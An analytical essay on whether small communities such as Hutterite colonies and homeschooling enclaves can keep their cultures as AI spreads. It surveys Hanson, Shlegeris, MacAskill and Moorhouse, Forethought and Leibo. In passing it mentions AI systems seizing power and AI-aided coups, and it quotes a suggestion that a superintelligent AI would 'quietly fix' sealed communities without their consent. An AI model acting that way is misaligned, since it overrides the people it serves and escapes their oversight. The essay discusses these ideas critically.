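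They assumed that AI reduces variation, based on experiments about sameness in writing and ideas, and they say their model lacks strong empirical validation. The model is also about skill, not values. Still, it shows how a choice that makes sense for each child can be bad for the singing, and suggests that a half-open border may not be enough to prevent this.

Small cultures have faced mass entertainment before. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* reports that the Amish grew from about 5,000 people in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, even though many of their young people left. Radio and television spread during those years, but the Amish mostly kept them out of their homes, so their growth is better evidence that a small culture can survive by refusing a medium than that it can survive while using one. Other minorities fared worse. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a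 scholar of Catalan on French families in which grandparents and grandchildren no longer share a first language, though the cause there was a state that wanted one language for everybody.

How reassuring the past is depends on what AI is. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes the view, put forward by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans in 2025, that large models are a cultural technology that reorganises what people have made, like the printing press or the market, rather than a new kind of agent. If so, groups that coped with print and television have a fair chance of coping with AI. But the comparison fits a song recommender better than an AI companion, which can remember a teenager's troubles and answer at two in the morning, as no broadcaster could.

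### Concentrated power

Even harsh governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave citizens influence beyond their votes, since officials could stall and soldiers could refuse to shoot. If AI generates most of a state's revenue and does most of its work, people lose that influence. The best existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to its citizens because it hardly taxes them.

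A colony of four hundred people never had much influence of this kind, however, since no government would fall if the Hutterites stopped paying taxes. A colony keeps its exemption from, say, military service because the wider public mostly respects the law, judges enforce it, and officials would be ashamed to imprison farmers. If the state no longer needs those people either, the exemption lasts only as long as the rulers choose to keep it. Small cultures would then lose their protection because the majority had lost its power, perhaps without anyone having considered them.

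Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* lists several ways power could concentrate: a coup aided by AI, automation that moves income from workers to owners of capital, and one country coming to dominate the rest. It adds that a small group that seized power together would probably have similar backgrounds, so it would be unlikely to include anyone who had ever lived in a commune.

### Hanson on monoculture and drift

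The economist Robin Hanson thinks that most of the erosion has already happened, without AI. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that cultures stay healthy through natural selection, which needs many different cultures and strong pressure on them, compared with how fast they and their surroundings change. In his view, all of these conditions have become worse:

| | Three hundred years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
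| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One dominant culture among the world's elites |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures | Cultures rarely die, and mainly birth rates differ |
| Surroundings | Population doubled in about a thousand years | The economy doubles in under twenty |
| Change from within | Communities were reluctant to change | People admire activists who change norms |

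Hanson exempts technology and business, where firms can still try different things and fail, and worries about norms that individuals can hardly change on their own, such as when to marry and how many children to have. Neighbours soon replaced a peasant culture whose norms went wrong, but a worldwide culture has no neighbours to replace it. By "maladaptive" Hanson means that a culture's lineage shrinks, which can happen even if its members are happy. His main evidence is falling fertility.

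Hanson therefore expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline and innovation to stall. He expects insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), to take over within a few centuries. A group that doubles every twenty years grows 32-fold in a century and about a thousandfold in two centuries, which would turn a few million people into a few billion. Hanson thinks these groups would then grow rich, form a new monoculture and drift too.

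This forecast is less encouraging for the survival of small cultures than it sounds. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, Hanson explains that high fertility is not enough because many young people leave, so the winning groups would also have to be insular. A commune like Twin Oaks, which depends on recruits, would lose out to both the monoculture and its successors. A critic's post, *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America*, attributes high fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. Where that is true, a culture might outlast all the others and still fail the test of whether its members are free to leave.

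The forecast also assumes that the groups will keep growing at the same rate for centuries, though they would have to find new land and livelihoods, and a billion people would find it harder to stay apart than a million. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, whose author interviewed Hanson and accepts much of his diagnosis, casts doubt on the link from population to innovation. It quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two scholars of cultural evolution, who think that universities and other institutions have made science less dependent on the number of people. AI could also do the research that a larger population would have done. Hanson grants that human-level AI could keep innovation going if it were cheap and arrived soon enough, which looks much more likely in late 2026 than when he wrote. But in *Our Eight Great Contests* he argues that such AI would probably suffer from cultural drift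 too. Faster research would not bring back the hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures.

### What a colony can do if its supplier changes the terms

How much AI systems would wear small cultures down depends partly on who controls the models. For example, a colony's school might use an AI tutor that teaches scripture as the truth, and the supplier might then announce that from September the tutor will present scripture as one view among several.

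| Who controls the models | What the colony can do | What may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One company or state | Petition, go to court, or teach without AI | The controller may influence the courts, and few people may still know how to teach |
| A few rivals | Move to another supplier, or bargain together with other colonies | The rivals may make the same change, and moving years of lessons and records is expensive |
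| Many local operators | Keep running the old version, or retrain it | The colony needs a machine and a skilled person, and exam boards may not accept its tutor |

If AI has a single controller, small cultures depend on its goodwill or on an authority strong enough to overrule it. Having a few rival companies is much better, but mainly as protection against the whims of one company. If a company is responding to a new law or to public anger, its competitors will probably respond the same way.

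Law could also help small cultures. Sahoo proposes that communities should be able to refuse or set conditions on the use of their cultural material in AI, and that citizens' assemblies with guaranteed seats for minorities should set binding rules for AI systems before they are released. Such rights would give small communities something to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that protects culture from AI also gains power over culture.

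A downloaded model is the only one of these protections that the colony can keep using without anyone's permission. The option is realistic at present because the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones. But it depends on a few developers who could stop publishing new models, and a tutor from 2026 may be of little use to a pupil taking exams in 2046. Many local models can also be less varied than their number suggests. Schmer-Galunder borrows the philosopher Yuk Hui's word "technodiversity" for a variety of technological paths that grow out of different views of the world, and many thousands of variants of one model family, Qwen, hardly provide that.

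A local tutor also does nothing about the songs on a teenager's phone or a government that no longer needs its citizens. Someone in the colony has to run the tutor, and that person can read every child's questions and decide how the tutor answers them.

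## The view that AI will let communities seal themselves off

Whoever runs a colony's tutor can make sure that its children never hear certain questions. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects that many communities will want this and that AI will make it work. In his essay *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000*, he imagines Christian families who, nearly a thousand years from now, still teach their children that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. AI keeps out any information that might change their minds.

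These families would live in an enclave, a community that tightly restricts its members' contact with outside people and information. Strict communities have long tried to do this, but Shlegeris thinks they have usually failed because children grow up and meet the outside world, and because even the most stubborn elders die.

### The four assumptions

Shlegeris calls his method "swerving around obstacles". He names a way AI could ruin the future, assumes that it doesn't happen, and looks at what could still go wrong. He sets aside four dangers:

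1. AI systems seize power. He assumes that they broadly do what people want.
2. A few people seize power. He assumes that power stays spread among people roughly as it is now.
3. AI takes people's jobs and leaves them poor. He assumes that taxes on AI companies give everyone enough to live on.
4. A central authority decides how far AI may help people hold on to their beliefs. He assumes something like present norms, under which American parents may teach their children at home.

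The last two assumptions simplify the story, but they also remove constraints on enclaves. A community whose members need outside jobs can't cut itself off completely, and a law requiring every AI tutor to present opposing views would let those views through the community's filter. The second and fourth assumptions also fit poorly with a future shaped by a few AI systems. If three or four companies supply nearly all AI, their policies could amount to a central rule about belief even if no government made one.

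### Danger outside, cheap walls inside

Shlegeris begins with the dangers outside the enclave. He spent much of his youth online without supervision and thinks it did him good, but he would be afraid to let a teenager do the same now, because websites have become much better at capturing attention. AI could try out new causes and provocations far faster than people can. It could also tailor manipulation to each person. At present, mostly the very rich are worth months of a skilled swindler's time. Once AI labour costs little compared with what an ordinary person owns, studying everybody will be profitable, and a stranger who flirts with you may be following a plan that took an AI system the equivalent of years to prepare.

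Meanwhile, keeping all this out would become much easier. A strict family today has to check books, films and websites, find an alternative textbook for every subject, and live near families who think alike. The material it ends up with is often worse than what everyone else has, because there are only so many talented writers and few write for small sects. Shlegeris thinks this shortage has helped hold society together. AI could write a sect ten thousand novels as gripping as secular bestsellers, teach calculus at the level of a top university without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child sends or receives.

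He thinks the main drawback of living in an enclave is lost opportunity, since children raised there often lack the qualifications and contacts that lead to good jobs. That drawback disappears if nobody needs a job and AI handles any remaining dealings with the outside. His last and most speculative step is that, if medicine ends ageing, the elders who made the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this step, because the filters would also work on each new generation.

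Some demand for such tools already exists. More than 3.4 million American children, about 6% of the school-age population, learn at home, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Researcher shows how AI can personalize learning for homeschooling families*. It describes a study of how AI could support their parents, partly by providing materials that match a family's values. But parents teach at home for many reasons, and perhaps only a few want to cut their children off from other views. Parental supervision also has gaps. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical outlet, cites studies in which nearly 30% of parents didn't know whether their teenager had ever used a chatbot, and four in ten had never discussed chatbots with their children.

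Some people in the communities most likely to seal themselves off with AI don't want it. Greer (2026), who teaches history at a Christian school in Kentucky, objects in *The Age of AI Parenting* that AI by its nature replaces reality with measurements and functions. Leigh Bortins, a leader in Classical Conversations, a Christian homeschooling programme with more than 50,000 families, wants to recruit parents to fight the use of AI in teaching children. Shlegeris hardly considers communities that refuse the tools altogether, as the Amish refused television. Such communities would avoid much of the manipulation, but they would still have to do all the work of finding books and teachers.

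### The pastor's question

Shlegeris describes how an enclave might begin. Within a year of AI becoming able to automate AI research, a pastor asks an AI system what more contact with AI will do to his congregation. The system answers that the members will lose their faith unless they deliberately use AI to defend it, in which case they will become more faithful over time. The pastor asks for advice and gets a detailed plan, with content filters, lessons that prepare young people to resist doubt, and ways to monitor them. Some of the congregation follow the plan and keep their faith while AI transforms the world around them, and for a long time afterwards.

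The pastor in this story asks a reasonable question, the system answers it honestly, and each family chooses for itself, without being deceived or forced. The families who ignore the plan matter as much as those who follow it because, under the forecast, they will stop believing. After a generation or two, the only believers left would be those with filters, and no parents would still be letting their children read widely and trusting the faith to hold.

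The fears that AI will make everyone alike and that it will seal communities off could both come true, for different families in the same church. Aggarwal's subsection of Ramsahoye describes the same pressure among whole societies. If only closed societies keep their culture, no central authority has to order societies to close their borders. The forecast in the pastor's story comes from Shlegeris, who says he isn't confident that events will go this way. The first step in that story would be wrong if moderately open churches can keep their young people.

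### A thousand years without a doubt

A colony's children might end up like everyone else's in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues, whereas in Shlegeris's they end up like their own great-grandparents. There could then be hundreds of distinct cultures in the year 3000, but hardly anyone in them would ever have seriously considered another.

If survival only means that the group still exists, the homeschoolers do extremely well, since they would last about twice as long as the Hutterites have so far. They also pass on their values, arguably better than any culture in history, but the families may not be the ones doing it. The enclave's AI writes the stories, gives the lessons and chooses what reaches the children, which looks a lot like what Sahoo calls "memetic capture". But the AI follows the elders' instructions, so whether the community has lost control of its culture depends on whether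 the elders' wishes count as the community's.

The third test, whether the group decides on its own changes, has the same difficulty. The first parents chose the filters, but their great-grandchildren inherit them. If the filters also remove every argument against filtering, the great-grandchildren have very little basis for deciding whether to keep them. Like the nurses in the colony's clinic, they may also have less say than the company that supplies the software.

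A community could pass the exit test even if its members never think of leaving. In the world Shlegeris describes, members could perhaps afford to leave, because the income that lets a community live apart would also support someone who left. But imagine a thirty-year-old woman who has never read anything kind about life outside, and whose every doubt an AI system has noticed and answered by the same evening. She is free to leave, but the idea doesn't occur to her. Ramsahoye mentions a more extreme possibility, in which states use AI to design people whose values fit their society from the start, so that nobody wants to leave. He thinks that even if every closed society were good and everyone happened to live in the right one, something would be missing, because nobody could move and no society could learn from another.

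AI might also cut people off from their own community. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a possible "atomisation", in which each person and their AI systems develop their own standards of what to believe. In a milder version, people form an "archipelago of bespoke subcultures", which can each sustain their own reality to some degree but can't support a lasting public world. The paper finds some signs of this milder version online but says it isn't clear how far they reflect life offline. Atomisation would threaten a church from inside, since each member of the congregation could end up with a private religion. Church leaders would then have a reason to control members' AI advisers as well as their reading, which would make the monitoring more intrusive.

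Outsiders may have their own political reasons to care about these enclaves. Shlegeris thinks it plausible that only people alive when advanced AI arrives will keep the right to vote, since otherwise power would go to whoever has the most descendants. If those voters never die, enclave members could remain an important voting bloc forever.

### Would people choose this?

Many people Shlegeris knows think he is too pessimistic. They argue that people who reflected carefully, with good information, would not choose to seal themselves off. In their view, the homeschoolers would eventually notice that the geological evidence contradicts them, and fundamentalists would work through their doubts and arrive at a subtler faith or none. Shlegeris replies that most people won't agree to reflect in this way. Whether such reflection would bring people together is a separate dispute.

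Shlegeris contrasts a belief at the core of someone's identity, such as faith in Christ, with a principle about forming beliefs, such as "believe what you would believe if you were smarter and better informed". When the two conflict, he expects most people to keep the core belief. If a devout Christian is told that a superintelligent AI has judged her faith unfounded, he thinks she will drop the AI, perhaps for an equally good competitor that gives the opposite answer. He suspects that his friends, who value truth-seeking above almost everything, assume most people's minds work like theirs. *The religion problem in AI alignment* makes the related complaint that people who picture good futures with AI usually leave religion out or keep it as a quaint relic.

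Shlegeris offers no data for this claim about psychology, and some people do leave strict churches after reading or hearing something that troubles them. But they had to come across it first, so if the filters work, his argument doesn't depend on believers being unusually stubborn.

Readers' replies to the essay were mainly about the filters. One reader argued that the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind require their models to be objective, and so rule out an AI that keeps people uninformed. Another thought OpenAI's rules would let a community's leaders write standing instructions that made an assistant withhold whatever conflicted with the community's doctrine. This reader still expected governments and companies to find rules that would prevent Shlegeris's outcome. Shlegeris replied that this might require banning AI systems that people want to buy, and that prescribing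 how everyone must reflect seemed illiberal to him.

If only a few companies supply AI, this disagreement may matter more than the one about psychology, because those companies could refuse to sell the pastor his plan. He could still run an open-weight model, though, as long as good ones remain available.

A different reader doubted that anyone could keep a person away from honest chatbots for life. Out of curiosity or by accident, she would eventually talk to one that cared about her welfare, and it would persuade her to stay in touch until they had talked everything through. Shlegeris answered that an honest chatbot and one that tries to take all her money pose the same problem for the people guarding her, and that they could reasonably have an AI monitor her conversations with both. This is hard to rebut, because any filter against swindlers requires a judgement about who is honest, and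 the enclave will make that judgement by its own standards.

*What's your p(weird)*, a post on LessWrong, raises the opposite fear, that people's values could wander without limit if AI both does whatever they currently want and shapes what they want. The post puts the chance of this at roughly 50%. A commenter answered that values change under pressure, for example when fundamentalist parents must choose between sending their children to schools that draw them away and leaving them without careers. Once such pressures end, the commenter expects value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. The post's writer replied that a superintelligent AI would probably "just step in and quietly fix" a sealed community, because most people outside would want it to. That might free the people inside, but an AI that did this could also end any small culture the majority disliked.

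### The case for closing the door

Shlegeris concedes to defenders of enclaves that, in the world he describes, parents are correct to think the outside is dangerous. Wei Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, gives a reason to think the danger could last. He suspects that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how it can succeed, and that this could take several decades at least. Until then, a parent may have no reliable way to let in honest arguments and keep out manipulative ones, so blocking a great deal could be the cautious choice. It would also be harder to build the selective defences that Aggarwal's safe middle region depends on.

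Some parents distrust the AI tutors themselves. *Is AI coming for your kids*, from the conservative newsletter Instapundit, argues that such systems are unlikely to stay free of indoctrination. It advises people on the right to find their own AI platforms and suggests a certificate to show parents which ones are least likely to indoctrinate. This would isolate children much less than an enclave would, since a child with a conservative tutor can still have liberal friends.

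Openness is itself a contested value. Suppose a father believes his daughter will suffer forever in hell if she loses her faith. *The religion problem in AI alignment* points out that futurists don't usually count this outcome among the catastrophes. Asking him to expose her to every argument means asking him to risk her eternal suffering for a principle he doesn't share. He may think tradition and revelation are better guides than open debate.

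The defence is strongest when the filter protects young children or blocks manipulation. It is weaker when the filter hides the age of rocks from a forty-year-old woman. It also matters who would want such a filter. The American Conservative published a letter from a 28-year-old man, raised in a homeschooling group and a conservative church, about the "Benedict Option", Rod Dreher's proposal that Christians withdraw into close communities. He guessed that many parents would join because they craved control, though others would join to preserve their faith. This is one man's guess, but tools that can read every message would appeal most to the parents who crave control.

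A community could keep its filter and still treat its adults better than Shlegeris's homeschoolers do, but what it owes its children is a separate question. It could stop monitoring people at eighteen, show every adult a list of the subjects it blocks, and let adults vote on the list each year, although the father who believes in hell might well vote to keep the whole list.

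## The view that values should converge or bargain, and the case against it

Shlegeris's homeschoolers and their secular neighbours stay at peace because they hardly meet. William MacAskill, who proposed viatopia, and his colleague Fin Moorhouse hope for something better. Their essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, asks how people who disagree about morality could still reach a future close to the best possible one. It assumes that such futures are rare, because a mistake about one important moral question could lose most of the future's potential value. Nozick's world of peaceful communities could therefore be pleasant and still fall far short of the best possible future.

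MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two main ways to do better. Most people with power might come to hold the right values and act on them, or a minority who hold those values might bargain with everyone else. Either way, lasting disagreement isn't a goal in itself.

### If everyone thought for longer

MacAskill and Moorhouse set a demanding standard for convergence. Most people with power must arrive at the same moral view, the view must be correct, and they must want to act on it. They must also want to do whatever is best, even if it turns out to be different from what seems best to them now, such as helping the poor. If nearly anyone would meet this standard after enough reflection, it would hardly matter how many people held power, since even a world dictator would work out what was right and do it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

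There are some reasons to expect values to converge. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Many moral disagreements are about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. AI could settle many such questions and point out mistakes in reasoning. The World Values Survey finds that societies tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression as they grow richer.

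MacAskill and Moorhouse don't find this convincing. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them may not last once everyone has plenty. A person who values only pleasure might then choose a life of constant bliss with almost no desires, which someone who values satisfying desires would consider nearly worthless. The trend in the surveys may also depend on an economy that needs human workers. And people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could diverge as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

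Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church once treated polygamy as a defining practice, and the American federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, had what the essay calls a convenient revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Their disapproval is sincere, but government pressure started the change, so it is a poor example of people reasoning their way to agreement. Comparing only the beliefs before and after would hide that pressure and suggest that a minority had come round to the majority's view.

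The essay's main argument against convergence, which doesn't depend on history, is that we can't count on people coming to share values whether or not there is a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks. If there is one, most people may find it alien and decline to act on it or even to learn it. If there isn't, nothing leads people who start with different values to the same ones. Even two utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

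More AI wouldn't necessarily help. According to Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, MacAskill imagined in 2018 that ten billion people would debate these questions for 10,000 years, but some people in the field now think weeks or months might be enough. Torges thinks the shorter estimate confuses learning with "becoming", his term for changing what you value. Suppose an AI system simulates a woman's future and reports that after enough thought she would give up her desire for revenge. The report might give her something to think about, but she would still want revenge until she went through the change herself, and a different method of simulated reflection might have given a different answer. The same would be true of a Hutterite who was told that his wiser self would be an atheist, and he might not have agreed to ask in the first place.

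### Trade between people who disagree

People can sometimes promote each other's values without sharing them. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling in exchange for Annie no longer littering, both think the world has improved. This is moral trade, an exchange that people make at least partly because it improves the world by their own standards.

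MacAskill and Moorhouse think the gains from bargaining could be enormous. If most people want a comfortable human civilisation and a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe, the majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could take the other galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. People can also share the same resources by creating a "hybrid good". For example, those who care only about bliss and those who care mainly about wisdom could found a society whose members have both. Superintelligent AI could help by searching for such deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

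Trade is easiest between people who want different kinds of things. In another of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob care about worshipping different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie would probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship can be exclusively for Annie's god and also satisfy Bob. Similarly, a Hutterite colony might bargain more easily with conservationists who want a wetland restored than with a rival church that wants the colony's children as members.

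It is also easier to trade with people whose wants have a limit. Someone has linear values if twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them, as for a person who wants as many happy beings as possible. Two people with different linear values will usually compete for everything there is. A commune of ninety people wants only its land, a livelihood and neighbours who leave it alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a small fraction of all resources could create a future that people with many different, easily satisfied views would consider nearly ideal. They recommend doing this, which is the most encouraging part of their essay for small cultures.

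A deal that protected a small commune would be more a gift than a bargain. What each side gets from a deal depends on how well it would do without one, and a commune whose work nobody needs has little to withhold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a majority could vote to ban something it barely cares about but a minority values highly. For example, a ban on teaching children at home might not affect most voters but could end a commune.

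Threats are another danger. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. An ordinary trade doesn't have this effect, because either side can refuse it and be no worse off.

On many moral views, suffering counts for more than happiness, so carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the good that trade achieves. Even if nobody carries one out, conscientious people could lose most of what they own to extortion, since they are less likely to make threats themselves. Groups attached to one place or practice would be easy targets, because everyone knows what they can't bear to lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats deeply, but they doubt that everyone would accept a legal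 system that reliably prevented them. There isn't much public writing on the subject, partly because people fear that discussing threats will encourage them.

On balance, they find trade more promising than convergence. MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. He now puts the figure at 5–10%.

### How many people should hold power

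Trade can serve a rare set of values only if somebody with power holds them. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought uses simple models to estimate how many powerholders that would take. One model supposes that, after a burst of AI progress, the resources of space go up for auction, and that there are four types of powerholder:

- Bodhisattvas, a name borrowed from Buddhism, hold the correct values and want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings.
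- Rivals want the same distant galaxies for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched wilderness.
- Easygoers want a good life for people in the Milky Way and don't much care about the rest.
- Destroyers would wreck most of what others value, whether on purpose or through recklessness.

Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies and leave the distant ones cheap. Bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them, so if there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal wealth, and no destroyers, the future achieves this share of its possible value:

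B / (R + B)

Three bodhisattvas and one rival give 3/4. With no bodhisattvas the share is zero, however pleasant life in the Milky Way may be.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva. The chance that a random group of N powerholders includes at least one is 1 − 0.9999ᴺ, which is about 1% for 100 powerholders and 63% for 10,000. The table also includes rivals, assumed to be as common as bodhisattvas, and its last column adds destroyers, at an illustrative rate of one in 100,000.

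| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva | Average share of value, no destroyers | Average share of value, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 18% |

Without destroyers, the share levels off at one half, because a larger group brings in as many new rivals as bodhisattvas. With destroyers, the share falls again as the group grows, because a single destroyer reduces the value to zero. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, which puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000. It gives this result less weight than the others because it doubts that one person could do so much damage.

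The estimated rate of bodhisattvas is also a guess. Forethought multiplies the chance that a person is strongly committed to doing good (0.1–50%), the chance that such a person reflects in the right way (10–50%), and the chance that they start with the right intuitions (1–100%). The result ranges from one in a million to one in four.

Spreading power can also help people pay for things that everybody values a little. Suppose a dollar spent on your own projects is worth 1 to you, and a dollar spent on some shared good is worth m, a small fraction. If all N powerholders give a dollar, each gives up 1 and gains m × N, so the deal is worthwhile only if

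N ≥ 1/m

If m is one thousandth, it takes at least a thousand people. With a million people, each gets back a thousand times what they gave up. Forethought thinks m could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to a millionth, so adding powerholders keeps helping until there are about a million.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, examines how such deals could work. Each person would like everyone else to pay, and an advanced society might offer new ways to free-ride. People could even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, and then nobody would ask them to contribute. The paper therefore favours governments that can tax, though it grants that a minority may have to pay for things it doesn't care about while its own favourite causes go unfunded. It also concedes that people today seem to give a fixed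 share of their money to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If that continued, such deals wouldn't increase spending on shared goods.

Finally, MacAskill mentioned in his interview the benefit of having equals who push back. Forethought estimates that most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred. Powerful champions of rare values could also draw attention to something everyone else had missed, which favours increasing the number further, up to about 10,000.

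Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, but warns that this figure is very sensitive to its guesses. The calculation assumes that the correct values are linear, and it ignores the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it. It also assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do, though a group that seized power together would differ less. Forethought's best guess is that the right number is higher than the models suggest.

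### A colony with no seat at the table

Only the values of people with power count in these models. Suppose ten thousand people run the world and none of them is a Hutterite. If every Hutterite colony closed tomorrow, B, R and N would stay the same. This is a strong argument against a coup, but it gives little reason to preserve a powerless community.

Forethought considers whether people without power could speak up for rare values. It expects them to be weak advocates, because they might lack the AI labour to develop their ideas and might not dare to offend the people they depend on. Powerful people might also not take them seriously. And one curious powerholder could have AI systems work out the strongest version of every known value system and invent millions of new ones. For that work, written records of a rare value system, such as a good library of Hutterite sermons, would be about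 as useful as the people who hold it.

Torges's distinction suggests a reply, though he doesn't discuss communes. If people come to hold a value only through years of practice, an AI system's best argument for common property can't replace people who have shared their money for forty years. Those people would know things that the argument leaves out, such as how sharing money affects a marriage.

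*The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) reports another reason to value unusual outlooks, one that doesn't depend on power. Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society benefits when some people explore strange moral ideas. Most of those ideas will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances, as the case against slavery was. This is a good reason to let people found communes, but a weaker reason to keep an old one going, since society may feel it has already learned what that commune had to teach.

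A small culture might also survive because outsiders like having it around. Suppose each of forty million people values a dollar spent on keeping a colony alive at one ten-millionth of a dollar spent on themselves. If they all agreed to give a dollar, the colony would receive forty million dollars, which would be worth four dollars to each of them. But MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor give "people living according to their own culture" as an example of a private good, the kind that such deals draw money away from. A colony that only its own members care about could therefore lose from these deals.

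### The quilt

The strongest opposition to the hope of convergence comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), who work mostly at Google DeepMind but speak for themselves. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, they reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same values. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace with a different one and still get a consistent geometry.

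Leibo and colleagues mainly criticise AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In such proposals, disagreement is a mistake that better thinking would correct. They prefer an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. Communities are the patches, and conventions and institutions are the stitches.

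People can live under common rules without sharing values. Drivers with different destinations obey the same traffic laws, and opposing parties follow the same procedures to pass laws. A Hutterite and an atheist who live next door to each other need to agree about the fence between them, but they don't need to agree about God. People may keep to a rule because they respect the process behind it, because it suits them, because they fear the police, or out of habit.

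In support, Leibo and colleagues cite research in which disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. They also argue that people can't easily tell which of their own rules are essential to cooperation and which are arbitrary, because breaking either kind draws the same disapproval. An outsider who wanted a colony to keep its honesty and drop its bonnets might not know whether the bonnets helped its members cooperate.

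They propose that AI systems take account of their setting, keep adjusting to feedback, and be shaped by the communities that use them, with control shared among many overlapping authorities. A colony could then have a tutor that followed its customs. But the company behind the underlying model would still set the basic safety limits, and the colony's customs would have to respect "broader societal constraints", so outsiders would still decide how different the tutor could be.

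The two camps are closer than they look, because MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that people will converge. The camps disagree about whether a peaceful society could still lack most of what matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could. Humans kill some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't strike or protest. People may also design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. Conventions grow out of conflicts among those able to cause trouble, so a patchwork of communities could stay stable while its members did something terrible, and it would also stay stable if it lost a community of four hundred people.

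Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by saying that researchers can study rigorously how societies settle conflicts, even if norms differ from place to place. They distrust long chains of abstract reasoning, in which a small change to a premise can reverse the conclusion. Forethought's argument, which starts with distant galaxies, ends with 10,000 powerholders and relies on a guess that ranges from one in four to one in a million, is a fair example. Courts and parliaments at least have a record that anyone can inspect. Leibo and colleagues also fear that pursuing one true vision will lead to coercion, but their quilt needs coercion too. Their own example is the American federal government's enforcement of school desegregation, and it is hard to explain why that was progress without appealing to some standard beyond stability.

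Experience could help decide between the convergence view and the patchwork view. Suppose people from very different traditions spent years with good information and AI advisers, and nobody punished them for dissenting. If they moved towards the same moral views and began to live by them, Leibo and colleagues would have to reconsider. If they settled their factual disputes but still disagreed about values as much as before, that would support the patchwork view. The advisers would have to come from developers with different approaches, since otherwise any agreement might only reflect what the advisers had in common.

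A dispute over land would be a better test of whether small groups can rely on conventions or need something to bargain with. A colony might refuse to sell a valley that has become very valuable as a site for data centres. If courts kept upholding the colony's title even though the state needed nothing from it, that would show that conventions can protect people who have nothing to trade. But most small groups would be at risk of losing their land if they could keep it only by offering something in return.

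## Why some communities last: the evidence on costly requirements

A colony could win every lawsuit over its valley and still fail because too few members did the farm work. If ninety people pool their income and share it equally, a member who earns the commune 18 dollars by working an extra hour gets 20 cents of it, so skipping that hour costs her only 20 cents. Sharing expenses also gives members little reason to limit their spending. On a traditional Israeli kibbutz, a settlement whose members share everything they earn, the community also paid for everyone's food, electricity and travel, so a family that left the heater on all day paid almost none of the bill.

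A free rider is someone who takes a group's benefits without doing a fair share of the work. A few free riders may not ruin a commune, but the other members notice them and start to feel foolish for working hard. The hopes and fears about AI described so far mostly concern what outsiders or machines might do to small communities. Many communes have fallen apart without outside interference, and researchers have studied for more than half a century why others lasted. Nearly all their evidence about how communities hold together comes from groups that had no AI to deal with, so any lesson for a world of AI tutors and administrators is an inference.

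### Why a pointless sacrifice might help

A commune can watch its members, shame the lazy ones and expel the worst. This works for tasks like milking cows, but it is harder to check whether someone teaches well or is patient with old people. Many groups have also had costly requirements, which are rules that make members give something up or set them apart from outsiders, such as food bans, dress codes or celibacy. These rules seem only to make membership less attractive.

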